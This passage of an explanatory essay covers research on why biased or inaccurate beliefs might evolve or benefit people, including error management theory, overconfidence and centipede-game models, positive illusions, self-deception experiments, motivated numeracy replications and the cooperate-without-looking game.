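Error management means making the less harmful mistake more often to make the more harmful one less often. Engineers do this when they design a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off because of burnt toast. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied the idea to human judgment in 2000, and *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extended it to many other biases. According to the theory, if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful one.

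Haselton and Buss's main example was courtship. How many children a man had depended largely on how many women he had sex with, so missing an opportunity was probably worse for him than being rejected. They predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, and that women, who risked more by trusting the wrong man, would underestimate men's willingness to commit. Experiments have found that men tend to see more interest than there is. Another example is that people who hear an object approaching expect it to arrive sooner than it does, and being ready too early is usually safer than being ready too late.

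The theory can explain both optimism and pessimism, because the direction of the bias depends on which error is more harmful. This makes it easy to invent an explanation for any bias after the fact, so the theory's value depends on whether someone can estimate the harm from each error independently.

### Whether cautious action needs a false belief

The threshold rule gives the walker no reason to believe that the object is a snake. The walker can step round it while knowing that 96% of similar-looking objects are sticks. McKay and Efferson's main objection to error management theory is that biased action is justified when one error has worse consequences than the other, but it requires no biased belief. Haselton and Nettle had blurred the distinction between action and belief by defining the adoption of a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true".

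Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, use a bet as an example. Ryan has a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. Wrongly refusing the bet would cost him $10,000 and wrongly accepting it would cost him $1, so accepting is worthwhile if his chance of winning is more than 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. He gains $99.01 on average by accepting, so he should accept even though he knows he will almost certainly lose.

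A false belief can even do harm when the person already takes the consequences of each error into account, because the danger then counts twice. If the walker exaggerated the odds of a snake twentyfold and kept to the 1% threshold, even objects that look like sticks would pass it, since each would seem to have a 1.1% chance of being a snake. The walker would then step round everything and lose 9,950 instead of 1,490. Beliefs also guide more than one decision, so someone who overestimates how many snakes are about may step round sticks safely but permanently give up a useful path.

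The theory's defenders reply that accurate beliefs may not have been available. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, point out that people often can't keep track of all the probabilities and potential losses, and that calculating with them would take effort and produce mistakes. Selection may have favoured a distorted belief because it took less effort to run, produced faster reactions, or needed only a small change to an existing brain. It may also have been the best design selection could reach, since a population can't pass through a worse design to get to a better one.

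McKay and Efferson accept that a biased belief could be useful under such limits, but they regard this as the theory's only new claim and say the rest follows from expected utility theory. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) similarly argue that biased cognition can be optimal, although biased outcomes are not, and that a proper theory would have to include the evolution of the mechanisms that limit the mind. The argument therefore depends on which limits people had. Some evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind consists of many specialised parts, which makes the argument harder to defend because selection should then have been able to perfect each part separately.

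Behaviour alone seldom shows which explanation is right. Someone who steps round a stick may think that snakes are common, that bites are terrible, or that bites matter in this sort of place, and any combination of these beliefs can lead to the same step. Some cautious behaviour involves no belief at all. People cough far more often than they need to clear their lungs, probably because an unnecessary cough does much less harm than an infection.

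Even a careful experiment can leave the question open. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people predict, one place at a time, whether they would find fruit. Participants expected the fruit to come in clumps, a form of the hot hand belief that would suit real foraging, where fruit does grow that way. But the computer placed the fruit at random, with even odds. Every way of guessing had the same chance of success, so the guesses don't prove that anyone held a false belief.

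### A model and an experiment

Efferson and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of costs from the effect of biased beliefs. In the model, people decide one after another which of two states the world is in. Each person gets a private hint and can see what the people before them chose. A biased person misreads some hints as pointing to the more dangerous state.

They found that unequal costs changed people's choices a great deal, but that biased perception consistently pushed beliefs the wrong way only if the bias was strong. Suppose people think that each hint is right 60% of the time. If there are no snakes, they should get a hint of a snake 40% of the time. If the bias raises this to more than 60%, they see more signs of snakes than they would expect even if there were snakes, so their belief in snakes keeps growing. If the bias raises it only to 50%, their belief never settles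 on the truth, but it doesn't move steadily away from the truth.

Their experiment in Zurich used the same design with 670 people. A die roll made the state red with probability 1/3 and blue with probability 2/3. Each person guessed the state after getting a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, a wrong guess cost the same in both states. In others, a wrong guess when the state was red cost 12 Swiss francs instead of 6.

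By Bayes' rule, someone with only their own hint should put the probability of red at 43% after a red hint and 25% after a blue one. When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for guessing red is 50%, so everyone should guess blue. When missing red is twice as bad as wrongly guessing red, the threshold falls to 33%, so people should follow their hint. In the experiment, the share of red guesses rose from 16.9% to 58.8%.

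The researchers also tried to trigger an evolved bias. Some psychologists think people are too quick to suspect hidden agents, because our ancestors had more to fear from overlooking an enemy than from imagining one. In some sessions, the instructions described the payoffs in the red state as rewards and punishments ("We will punish you") and those in the blue state as plain rises and falls in income. This wording had no detectable effect on people's guesses.

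This doesn't show that the bias is absent. A change of wording may be too weak to trigger it, like the slight cues in the social priming studies that failed to replicate. With only 20 sessions to compare, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. But it shows that people can become much more cautious about an error because it costs more, even when it involves no danger from our evolutionary past.

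Letting people see earlier guesses also produced shared mistakes without any sign of a bias. When the unequal costs offset the greater probability of blue, seeing those guesses made groups more uniform, and some settled mostly on the wrong colour. A mistake that many people share may therefore come from copying one another.

### Overconfidence in contests

The best-known model of how a false belief could evolve concerns overconfidence, which here means that a person believes they are stronger than they are. In the model by Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, two individuals want the same resource, which is worth r to whoever gets it. If only one claims it, that one gets it for free. If both claim it, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger gets the resource. An individual's expected fitness is

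E(f) = P(wins a fight) × (r − c) − P(loses a fight) × c + P(nobody else claims) × r

Nobody can see exactly how strong a rival is. In the simpler version of the model, each individual overestimates or underestimates its rival's strength by a fixed amount ε, with equal probability. Its estimate of its own strength is also off by k, which is positive if it is overconfident, zero if it is unbiased and negative if it is underconfident. An individual claims the resource if it thinks it would win.

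Take two people, Ann and Ben, in a population where everyone overrates themselves by ε. Ben looks to Ann exactly as strong as she really is. Since her impression is wrong by ε one way or the other, Ben is either weaker or stronger than she is, with equal probability. An unbiased person in Ann's place would see no reason to expect a win, but the overconfident Ann makes a claim. There are four equally likely results:

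| Ann is really | Ben's impression of Ann | What happens | Ann's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | too strong | Ben gives up | r |
| stronger | too weak | Ben fights and loses | r − c |
| weaker | too strong | Ben fights and wins | −c |
| weaker | too weak | Ben fights and wins | −c |

Ann's average payoff from claiming is (2r − 3c)/4, and her payoff from giving up is zero, so claiming is better when r is more than 1.5 times c. It is then also better when Ben looks stronger than Ann by less than ε. If he looks stronger by more than ε, he really is stronger, and she would lose a fight. The best amount of overconfidence is therefore ε, the size of the error people make about one another.

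Johnson and Fowler prove that when r/c, the ratio of benefit to cost, is above 3/2, the only stable outcome is a population of people who overrate themselves by ε. When r/c is between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident people is stable, and an unbiased population can also be stable if the errors are small. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. In a version where the errors follow a bell curve, overconfidence evolves when r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfidence when it is below. An unbiased population is stable in that version only if benefit and cost are exactly in balance. If the cost is higher for losers than for winners, overconfidence evolves at an even lower ratio.

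The model does not show that people in the past lived in the conditions that favour overconfidence. *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that it is speculation to say the prizes were usually worth the fight. The paper's study of four populations found that overconfidence varied with the subject matter, people's knowledge and the incentives.

Another important assumption is that individuals ask only whether they would win, ignoring the value of the prize (r) and the cost of a fight (c). Overconfidence makes up for this omission. Someone who judged their strength accurately and used r and c to work out the payoffs in the table would make the same claims as Ann. Johnson and Fowler show in their supplement that overconfident individuals behave as if they were calculating expected fitness. They argue that selection may have favoured overconfidence because it is faster and uses fewer resources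 than the calculation. It is less flexible, though, because a person born with it will keep making claims after the prizes have shrunk or the fights have become deadlier. Johnson and Fowler think this may have happened with personal aggression and war.

In a related simulation by Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (*Fortune Favours the Bold*, 2011), states compete and overconfident ones come to predominate. Neither model explains why people are also loss averse. Overconfidence encourages people to act while loss aversion holds them back, and Dawson and de Meza's *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* treats the existence of both as a puzzle for evolutionary theory.

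### Optimism in a game of taking turns

Optimism about other people's choices can also pay. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, study the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. The pot doubles each time someone passes, and whoever stops takes most of it. With six turns the payoffs are:

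| Who stops | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, turn 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Player 2, turn 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Player 1, turn 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Player 2, turn 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Player 1, turn 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Player 2, turn 6 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Nobody | 25.6 | 6.4 |

On the last turn, player 2 does better by stopping. Player 1 can foresee this and should stop on turn 5, so player 2 should stop on turn 4, and so on back to the start. Two selfish players who both reason this way, and expect each other to, will end the game on the first turn with a total of 0.5, although they could have shared 32. In experiments, people rarely stop on the first turn.

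In the model, 100 individuals play one another and tend to copy those who earn more. Some always stop as early as possible. Some don't reason about the other player and aim for the outcome with their highest payoff. The rest reason to a limited depth. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to someone who doesn't reason, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. At each step of reasoning, these reasoners make a mistake with probability ε. Unbiased reasoners can err in either direction, pessimists always err towards stopping earlier, and optimists always err towards stopping later.

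Selection nearly eliminated the strategy of stopping at once. With ε set at about 0.19 to match one experiment, optimists took over the whole population when selection was strong, and nearly all of them reasoned to only one level. With ε at about 0.06, to match another experiment, optimists made up more than 60% of the population, and most people reasoned to two levels. Deeper reasoning did worse because every extra step adds a chance of a mistake. At the strength of selection that best fitted the first experiment, the model had a stable mixture of about 60% level-1 optimists and 40% who didn't reason at all. Optimism had no clear advantage in a four-turn game but did better in an eight-turn game, where patience could earn much more.

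The result depends on people making mistakes when they reason. David Rand and Martin Nowak had earlier modelled the game without such mistakes, and the strategy of stopping at once won under strong selection. The mistakes also have to be fairly rare, because when ε is too high, people do better not to reason. Saponara and colleagues also assume that everyone starts from the same belief about the others and reasons in the same way. They note that a taste for risk could produce the same behaviour as optimism.

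The population also contained nobody who observed how the others actually played and chose the best reply. Stopping at once is best only for a player who expects the other to stop on the next turn, and in this population that expectation would usually be wrong. So the model shows that optimists can beat people who assume everyone is perfectly rational, but not that they can beat people with accurate beliefs.

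### Choosing evidence that fits one's views

Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, go further and derive a form of confirmation bias from the aim of making as few errors as possible. A person has to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether energy prices will rise or fall, and can choose which source to consult, such as a newspaper with a particular slant. Brody and colleagues represent each source and each hypothesis by an angle. If hypothesis k is true, a source at angle θ answers "yes" with probability

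cos²((θ − θ_k) / 2)

where θ_k is the angle of the hypothesis. The closer the source is to a true hypothesis, the more likely it is to say yes.

They then work out which source leaves the person with the smallest chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis. If the person thinks the hypotheses are equally likely, the best source is neutral between them. As the person grows more confident in one, the best source moves towards it. After each answer, the person updates by Bayes' rule and chooses again. If the hypotheses are 45 degrees apart and start out equally likely, the chance of error falls to 31% after one answer, 5% after ten and 1% after twenty. The person needs very little memory, because the latest answer and the number of answers determine the current credence.

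This defends ordinary confirmation bias less than it seems to. A source very close to the favoured hypothesis almost always says yes if that hypothesis is true, so a "no" from it is strong evidence against the hypothesis. The ideal person in the model therefore looks where a refutation would be most informative, and accepts one when it comes. The people in the death penalty experiment instead saw evidence for both sides and judged it by whether they liked the conclusion.

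The derivation also relies on the mathematics of quantum probability, though Brody and colleagues don't suggest that the brain is a quantum computer. The derivation assumes that consulting two sources in a different order can lead to different beliefs, and that the sources lack the joint probability distribution that ordinary probability theory requires. Whether people's evidence has this structure is an open question. Brody and colleagues measure the benefit against someone who can consult only one weak source, so part of it comes from having a choice. They also assume that no source is trying to deceive, and admit that the bias can be harmful when a source is deceptive.

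### Fitness and food

Behaviour that raises fitness can look irrational to someone who measures success by something else. Suppose a small bird has 5 units of energy and needs 10 by dusk to survive a cold night. One feeding place will certainly give it 4 units. Another has a 40% chance of giving it 8 units and otherwise gives nothing, for an average of 3.2. The bird should choose the second place, because it will starve if it chooses the first and has a 40% chance of surviving if it chooses the second. If it already had 7 units, it should choose the first, which would guarantee its survival. An observer who counted only food would say that the hungry bird chose wrongly and that its preferences were inconsistent, but both choices give it the best chance of survival.

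Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* (2014) that experiments on decisions usually take place in highly simplified settings, unlike the complex and varied world in which animals evolved. A rule that works well in that world may produce strange choices in a laboratory. This is a reason to ask whether a bias has a use before calling it a defect, although it doesn't show that any particular bias does.

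### What is good for genes and what is good for people

Even a bias that selection did favour may not be good for the person who has it, because fitness can differ from the person's own aims. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, distinguish evolutionary rationality from normative rationality. According to Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Stanovich and West hold that deliberation is mainly concerned with the normative kind. Stanovich developed the idea in his book *The Robot's Rebellion*, which treats people as vehicles that genes use to copy themselves. Showing that something is or was adaptive is not an argument that it is rational, according to a reader's notes on the blog Scattered Thoughts.

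The threshold rule can weigh errors by their effect on fitness or by how much they matter to the person, so the same situation can have two different thresholds. Suppose that in the past a missed chance of sex reduced a man's fitness nine times as much as a rejection did. The fitness threshold for approaching a woman would then be a 10% chance that she is interested. If a man today wants no more children and minds making a woman uncomfortable as much as he minds missing a chance, his own threshold is 50%. A bias that suits the 10% threshold makes him act against his own aims, even if it evolved as Haselton and Buss suppose.

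In *Adaptationism* (2021), the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby object to using modern aims as the standard. They accept that the methods of mathematicians, economists and philosophers are useful for new problems such as producing scientific knowledge, but they say that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by them. This is a fair point about what the mind evolved to do. It doesn't help a person decide how to think, because someone who wants to know whether a medicine works has that aim whether or not it evolved.

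The environment may also have changed since the bias evolved, so the bias can be badly wrong about the relative harm of different errors today. In most cities, for example, cars kill far more people than snakes do. Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, studied 492 people in one Texas county early in the pandemic. Those with a higher clinical risk of severe disease knew they would probably become more ill if infected, but thought they were less likely to catch the virus. This remained true after the researchers controlled for household size and exposure at work. These people were also less distressed and had travelled more within Texas.

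They may really have been less likely to catch the virus for some reason the researchers didn't measure, and the study can't show that optimism evolved. But it illustrates how a comforting belief could be dangerous when the threat is new. Anneli Jefferson makes a more general objection to explaining optimism by error management. It is hard to see how optimism about one's health could be the less harmful mistake when it leads people to neglect serious risks. For example, smokers who underestimate their risk of lung cancer are less likely to have a plan to quit. Optimism may also make people complacent by persuading them that things will turn out well whatever they do. Its strength also varies with people's mood, their information and whether they expect to be held accountable for their predictions, none of which follows from how harmful each error is.

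Still, people's aims often promote their genetic fitness. Almost everyone wants to stay alive and healthy, so a bias that helped with this in the past may still help where the dangers are similar. A hiker in snake country has little reason to train away a tendency to jump at sticks. The case for keeping a bias is weaker when the person's aims differ from fitness, when the relative harm of the two errors has changed, or when the person can estimate the probability and the harms well enough to use the threshold rule directly.

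Someone who corrects an exaggerated belief needs another source of caution. If a forest walker learns that 96% of the things that look like snakes are sticks, and from then on always acts on the most likely possibility, their beliefs will be more accurate but they will tread on ten times as many snakes.

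## When inaccurate beliefs benefit the people who hold them

The forest walker can give up the false belief about snakes and still be cautious. Some false beliefs may be harder to replace, because the benefit comes from the belief itself. Psychologists have proposed that an inflated opinion of oneself keeps a person happy, that sincere overconfidence persuades other people, and that sharing a group's mistakes keeps a person in the group.

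### Thinking well of oneself

In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) argued against the common view that mental health requires an accurate picture of oneself and the world. They described three "positive illusions" that most people have: too high an opinion of themselves, an exaggerated sense of control over events, and unrealistic optimism about the future. They claimed that these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively.

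Part of the evidence was that mildly depressed people seemed to lack the illusions. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students press a button and judge how much control it gave them over a light. When the button did nothing, depressed students tended to realise this, while the others thought they had some control. Psychologists called the finding depressive realism, and textbooks summed it up as "sadder but wiser".

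In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) retested the theory that depressed people are more realistic, using 246 people recruited online and 134 students. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, each person had 40 chances to press a button that might turn on a light. For two groups, the button had no effect. The light came on a quarter of the time in one group and three quarters in the other. A third group had some control over the light. Among the students, depression made little difference to how much control people thought they had. In the online sample, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result. Depression was also unrelated to how far people overestimated their scores on an intelligence test.

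Alloy told a reporter that this was not a direct replication (Jordan News, *Sadder but wiser?*, 2022). It repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results, and the participants who weren't depressed did not show the usual illusion of control. The last objection is fair, since depressed people can't be more realistic than others who are already realistic. But the missing illusion also counts against Taylor and Brown's view that the illusion is normal. A 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies had already found that depressive realism was small on average and depended on the method used.

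The failure of depressive realism removes one argument for the theory but does not refute it. After the psychologists Randall Colvin and Jack Block criticised the 1988 paper, Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994) that the evidence about depressed people showed only who had the illusions. They had used other studies to argue that the illusions benefit people.

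Those studies don't separate inflated self-views from deserved ones. People who rate themselves highly tend to say they are happy, but some of them rate themselves highly because they really are capable or popular, which would make anyone happier. A good mood may also improve a person's opinion of themselves. Michael Dufner and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of inflated self-views in a 2019 meta-analysis of about 300 samples. People with inflated views reported better psychological adjustment, but other people had less favourable opinions of them, at least after the first meeting.

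Optimism about money doesn't seem to help. Chris Dawson and David de Meza compared the financial expectations of about 1,600 British people with what happened to them over 18 years. Those with accurate expectations had higher well-being than both optimists and pessimists. Neither study can show cause and effect, so a slightly flattering self-image could still be good for people, but there is little reason to think people need one to avoid depression.

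### Believing one's own sales pitch

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. He and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the theory in full in 2011. A liar has to remember the truth while telling a different story, and may give the lie away by looking nervous. Someone who believes the story has neither problem, and others will probably blame them less than they would blame a liar if they find out it is false.

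Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested two parts of this theory, that the prospect of persuading someone makes people more confident and that this confidence then makes them more persuasive. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The researchers told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short interviews that they had done well. Everyone then privately stated how likely they thought they were to be among the top two in their group. A second experiment repeated this part with 400 people.

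| Experiment | Average stated chance, expecting interviews | Average stated chance, not told of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| First (288 people) | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Second (400 people) | 60.8% | 54.4% |

Two of every four people are in the top two, so people's average estimate of their chance of being there should be 50%. Participants were overconfident on average, and those who expected to persuade someone were more so. In the first experiment, the difference between the groups lost statistical significance when the researchers left out one very pessimistic person. The difference in the second was more robust, and combining the experiments gives a gap of about 6 percentage points (d = 0.31).

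To test whether confidence helps contestants, the researchers gave each one a hint before the interviews, a coloured ball that was right three times out of four. By luck, some contestants therefore became more confident than others with the same score. In the interview, each contestant stated in one sentence their chance of being in the top two, and the employer, who was paid for accuracy, then estimated that chance. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). About half of the gain came from the higher number the contestant stated, and the rest from something in their manner.

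A rise of 6 points in confidence would therefore improve an employer's estimate by about 2 points. That is a small advantage, but the error cost almost nothing. The researchers paid for private estimates in such a way that a person who misjudged their chance by x lost, on average,

loss = €3 × x²/2

For an error of 6 points (x = 0.06), this is about half a cent. The experiment shows that people become overconfident when persuasion pays and mistakes cost almost nothing. It can't show that they would still become overconfident if a decision such as whether to give up a job also depended on the belief.

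Employers may also learn to detect unwarranted confidence. In some sessions they had a three-minute lesson on spotting lies, and contestants' confidence did not seem to help them. But by chance very few contestants in those sessions got a misleading ball, so the researchers could not separate the effect of confidence from that of real ability.

People also seem able to talk themselves into a convenient belief only when the facts leave some doubt. In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), advisers who knew before comparing investments that they would earn more for recommending one of them came to think better of it. Their advice stayed biased when they had even a minimal justification for it, but not when the researchers removed every justification.

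### Agreeing with one's friends

Dan Kahan has argued that false political beliefs can be sensible for the individuals who hold them. One person's opinion about climate change or gun control has practically no effect on policy, so being wrong does that person no harm. But if the opinion has become a sign of loyalty to a group, people who dissent can lose their friends' trust, their standing in the community or even work. On this view, people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing, which Kahan calls identity-protective cognition. It should affect only the few factual questions that have become signs of loyalty, and not questions such as whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, on which Americans don't divide by party.

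The theory makes a surprising prediction about people who are good at reasoning. They have the same reason as everyone else to agree with their group, and more skill at finding grounds to do so. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this with 1,111 American adults and a table of invented results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
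|---|---|---|
| Patients who used a new skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Most people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. But 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it, so the cream made things worse. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on concealed handguns, with cities in place of patients and crime in place of rashes. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of each group, so the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime in one version and increased it in the other.

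Overall, 59% of people answered wrongly. Numeracy, or skill and care in reasoning with numbers, helped people a great deal with the skin cream problem. It helped with the gun ban problem mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among people with low numeracy, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people check the easy answer carefully when they dislike it and accept it when it suits them.

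This finding became a famous argument against the hope that better reasoning would settle political disputes, but it has not replicated well. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with about 3,000 people and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024). *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) classes the Persson result as mixed, and counts one independent successful replication, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results.

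Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), disputed whether an early failed replication was convincing, and Kahan and Peters argued that such studies needed large samples of typical Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 people, twice as large as the original, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. They covered five issues, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether or not it did.

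People misread evidence in favour of their own side, but skill with numbers probably does not make this worse. It is less clear whether they do it to protect their place in a group. In Yu and Opfer's own experiment with 1,000 adults, numeracy did not increase bias towards a person's political side. In an unplanned analysis, it did increase bias towards the person's earlier opinion, as much for skin cream as for guns. Opinions about skin cream are unlikely to affect anyone's place in a group, so perhaps people are defending what they already think, which is often what their friends think too.

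### Reasoning in order to argue

In 2011, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber gave a more general explanation of one-sided thinking. They proposed that the ability to find and judge reasons evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and decide when to be persuaded. Someone in an argument needs reasons for their own side and can leave the other side to their opponent. On this view, a person thinking alone tends to collect support for their first idea, and nobody corrects them. In a group that disagrees, members look for faults in each other's reasons.

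Peter Wason's card puzzle is the standard evidence. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about 9% of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six.

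The groups did not succeed merely because one member already knew the answer. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of n includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.91^n

which is 38% for five people and 43% for six. Many groups must have reached the answer by discussion. The same thing happened with the Linda problem, where people made fewer errors after talking it over, and in the forecasting tournament, where volunteers randomly assigned to teams were more accurate than those working alone.

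Groups might do better than individuals whatever reasoning evolved for, because they have more ideas between them. A 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and others offers more specific evidence. People solved logic problems and wrote down their reasons, then later saw some of their own answers and reasons presented as another person's. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to do so when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong argument had been able to spot its flaw but hadn't looked for it in their own work.

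Discussion corrects people only if somebody disagrees. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, with separate groups for each city. Most people held more extreme views afterwards, even in private. Mercier and Sperber would expect this, since everyone in a group gave reasons for the same side. Unlike most political questions, the card puzzle also has an answer that anyone can check once they have heard the explanation.

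### Who bears the cost

Kahan's argument can be written as a comparison. Let S be what agreeing with the group is worth to a person, L the harm they would suffer from a bad policy, and p the chance that their own opinion decides whether the policy is adopted. Looking only at their own interests, they do better to share the group's mistake when

S > p × L

Suppose a bad policy would cost each of 200 million adults $1,000, and one person's mistaken belief has a 1 in 100 million chance of bringing it about. That person's own expected loss from being wrong is a thousandth of a cent, and almost any friendship is worth more. The total expected loss to all adults is $2,000. If everybody reasons selfishly, they all end up with the bad policy, which Kahan and colleagues compare to the overuse of common land. A person who cares about strangers as well as friends could reasonably decide that the $2,000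 loss outweighs a friendship.

The comparison changes when a person has to act on the belief, because the harm then falls on them directly and p is close to 1. Covid-19 vaccines are an example. Jacob Wallace and colleagues found that in Ohio and Florida, once all adults could be vaccinated, the excess death rate was 43% higher among registered Republicans than among registered Democrats. The gap was concentrated in counties with low vaccination rates. The researchers did not know who had been vaccinated, so other differences may explain part of it. Overconfidence also costs investors money. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found that the American households that traded shares most often in the early 1990s earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. They attributed the heavy trading to overconfidence.

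People sometimes keep such beliefs out of their practical decisions. Kahan has described farmers who deny that humans are changing the climate but plan their crops as if they accepted it. John Bullock and colleagues reported in 2015 that small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Some apparent false beliefs may therefore be statements of loyalty, which do a person less harm than believing them would.

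The benefits also shrink when others notice the inaccuracy. Delroy Paulhus had students meet in small discussion groups seven times. Those who overrated themselves made a good impression at the first meeting and a poor one by the last. In a mock trial run by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, a confident witness was at first more believable than a hesitant one, but after both turned out to be wrong about a detail, the hesitant one could seem more credible. Overconfidence is therefore most useful with strangers who will never check, as in a single job interview.

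Even when a false belief would benefit someone, they can't easily decide to adopt it. To judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm, they need an accurate estimate of both, and anyone who has made that estimate already knows the belief is false. They can still get some of the benefit through behavior, by keeping quiet about politics at a family dinner or stating their strengths firmly in an interview. In the Munich experiment, though, about half of the advantage of confidence came from the contestants' manner, which is harder to fake. A shared faith is harder still to imitate, and a believer who loses it may also lose a community.

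## Whether people who calculate are trusted less

People react to how someone decides as well as to what they believe. Suppose someone asks two colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, and the other first asks how many pages it has. Both do the work equally well, but the second makes a worse impression. If people generally react like this, someone who visibly weighs the pros and cons may lose trust even when they help.

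### Partners who cannot be tempted

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain by giving up the freedom to do what suits them best later, because this changes how other people treat them. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions can have this effect. In one of his examples, a thief wants a $200 briefcase that belongs to a man called Jones. Getting it back would take a day in court and cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If the thief knows that Jones always does what is best for him financially, the thief can safely steal it. If Jones is known for losing his temper and going to court regardless, the thief leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones keeps it without having to go to court.

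Frank thought that guilt and love do the same for trust. A shopkeeper can leave the till with someone who would feel too guilty to steal, but not with someone who works out each evening whether stealing would pay. These emotions help an honest person only if others can recognise them and cheats find them hard to fake. Critics also objected that feelings change, so a person could be truly in love today and leave tomorrow.

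In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers made a related point about apologies. He thought that someone who makes amends purely out of calculation deserves distrust, because the same calculation may later lead them to cheat.

### A game about looking

Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, turned this idea into a game between a helper and a partner. Each round has four steps:

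1. An envelope arrives containing the temptation, which is what the helper would gain this time by letting the partner down. It is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p.
2. The helper either opens the envelope or leaves it shut.
3. The helper either helps or lets the partner down.
4. The partner, who has seen both choices, either ends the relationship or continues it. If the partner continues, another round follows with probability w.

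The helper gets a payoff of *a* for helping, c_L for letting the partner down when the temptation is low, and c_H for doing so when it is high. Both c_L and c_H are larger than *a*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that helping is worth 1 to each of them, the low temptation is 2 and the high one is 30. The partner loses 20 whenever the helper lets them down. The temptation is low nine times out of ten, and w is 0.9. Someone who always helps can then expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, or a/(1 − w) in general.

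The table gives the helper's expected total. In both columns the partner leaves once the helper has let them down, but in the first column the partner also leaves if the helper opens the envelope.

| What the helper does | Partner leaves after a look | Partner accepts looking |
|---|---|---|
| Helps without looking | 10 | 10 |
| Looks, and always helps | 1 | 10 |
| Looks, and helps only when the temptation is low | 3.9 | 20.5 |
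| Always lets the partner down | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If the partner accepts looking, the helper does best by looking, helping on ordinary days and taking the 30 when it is offered. The partner then loses 5.8 on average and would have done better to leave at the start. If the partner leaves after a look, the helper does best by never looking, and each can expect 10.

Not looking is stable, meaning that neither person gains by changing their behaviour alone, when

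a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c_L + (1 − p) × c_H

The left side is the value of the relationship to the helper, and the right side is the average temptation. The average matters because a look ends the relationship anyway, so a helper who is willing to lose it may as well take whatever the envelope holds. In the example, the average temptation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8, well below 10. For a helper who looks every time and still always helps, the condition is much harder to meet:

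a / (1 − w) ≥ c_H

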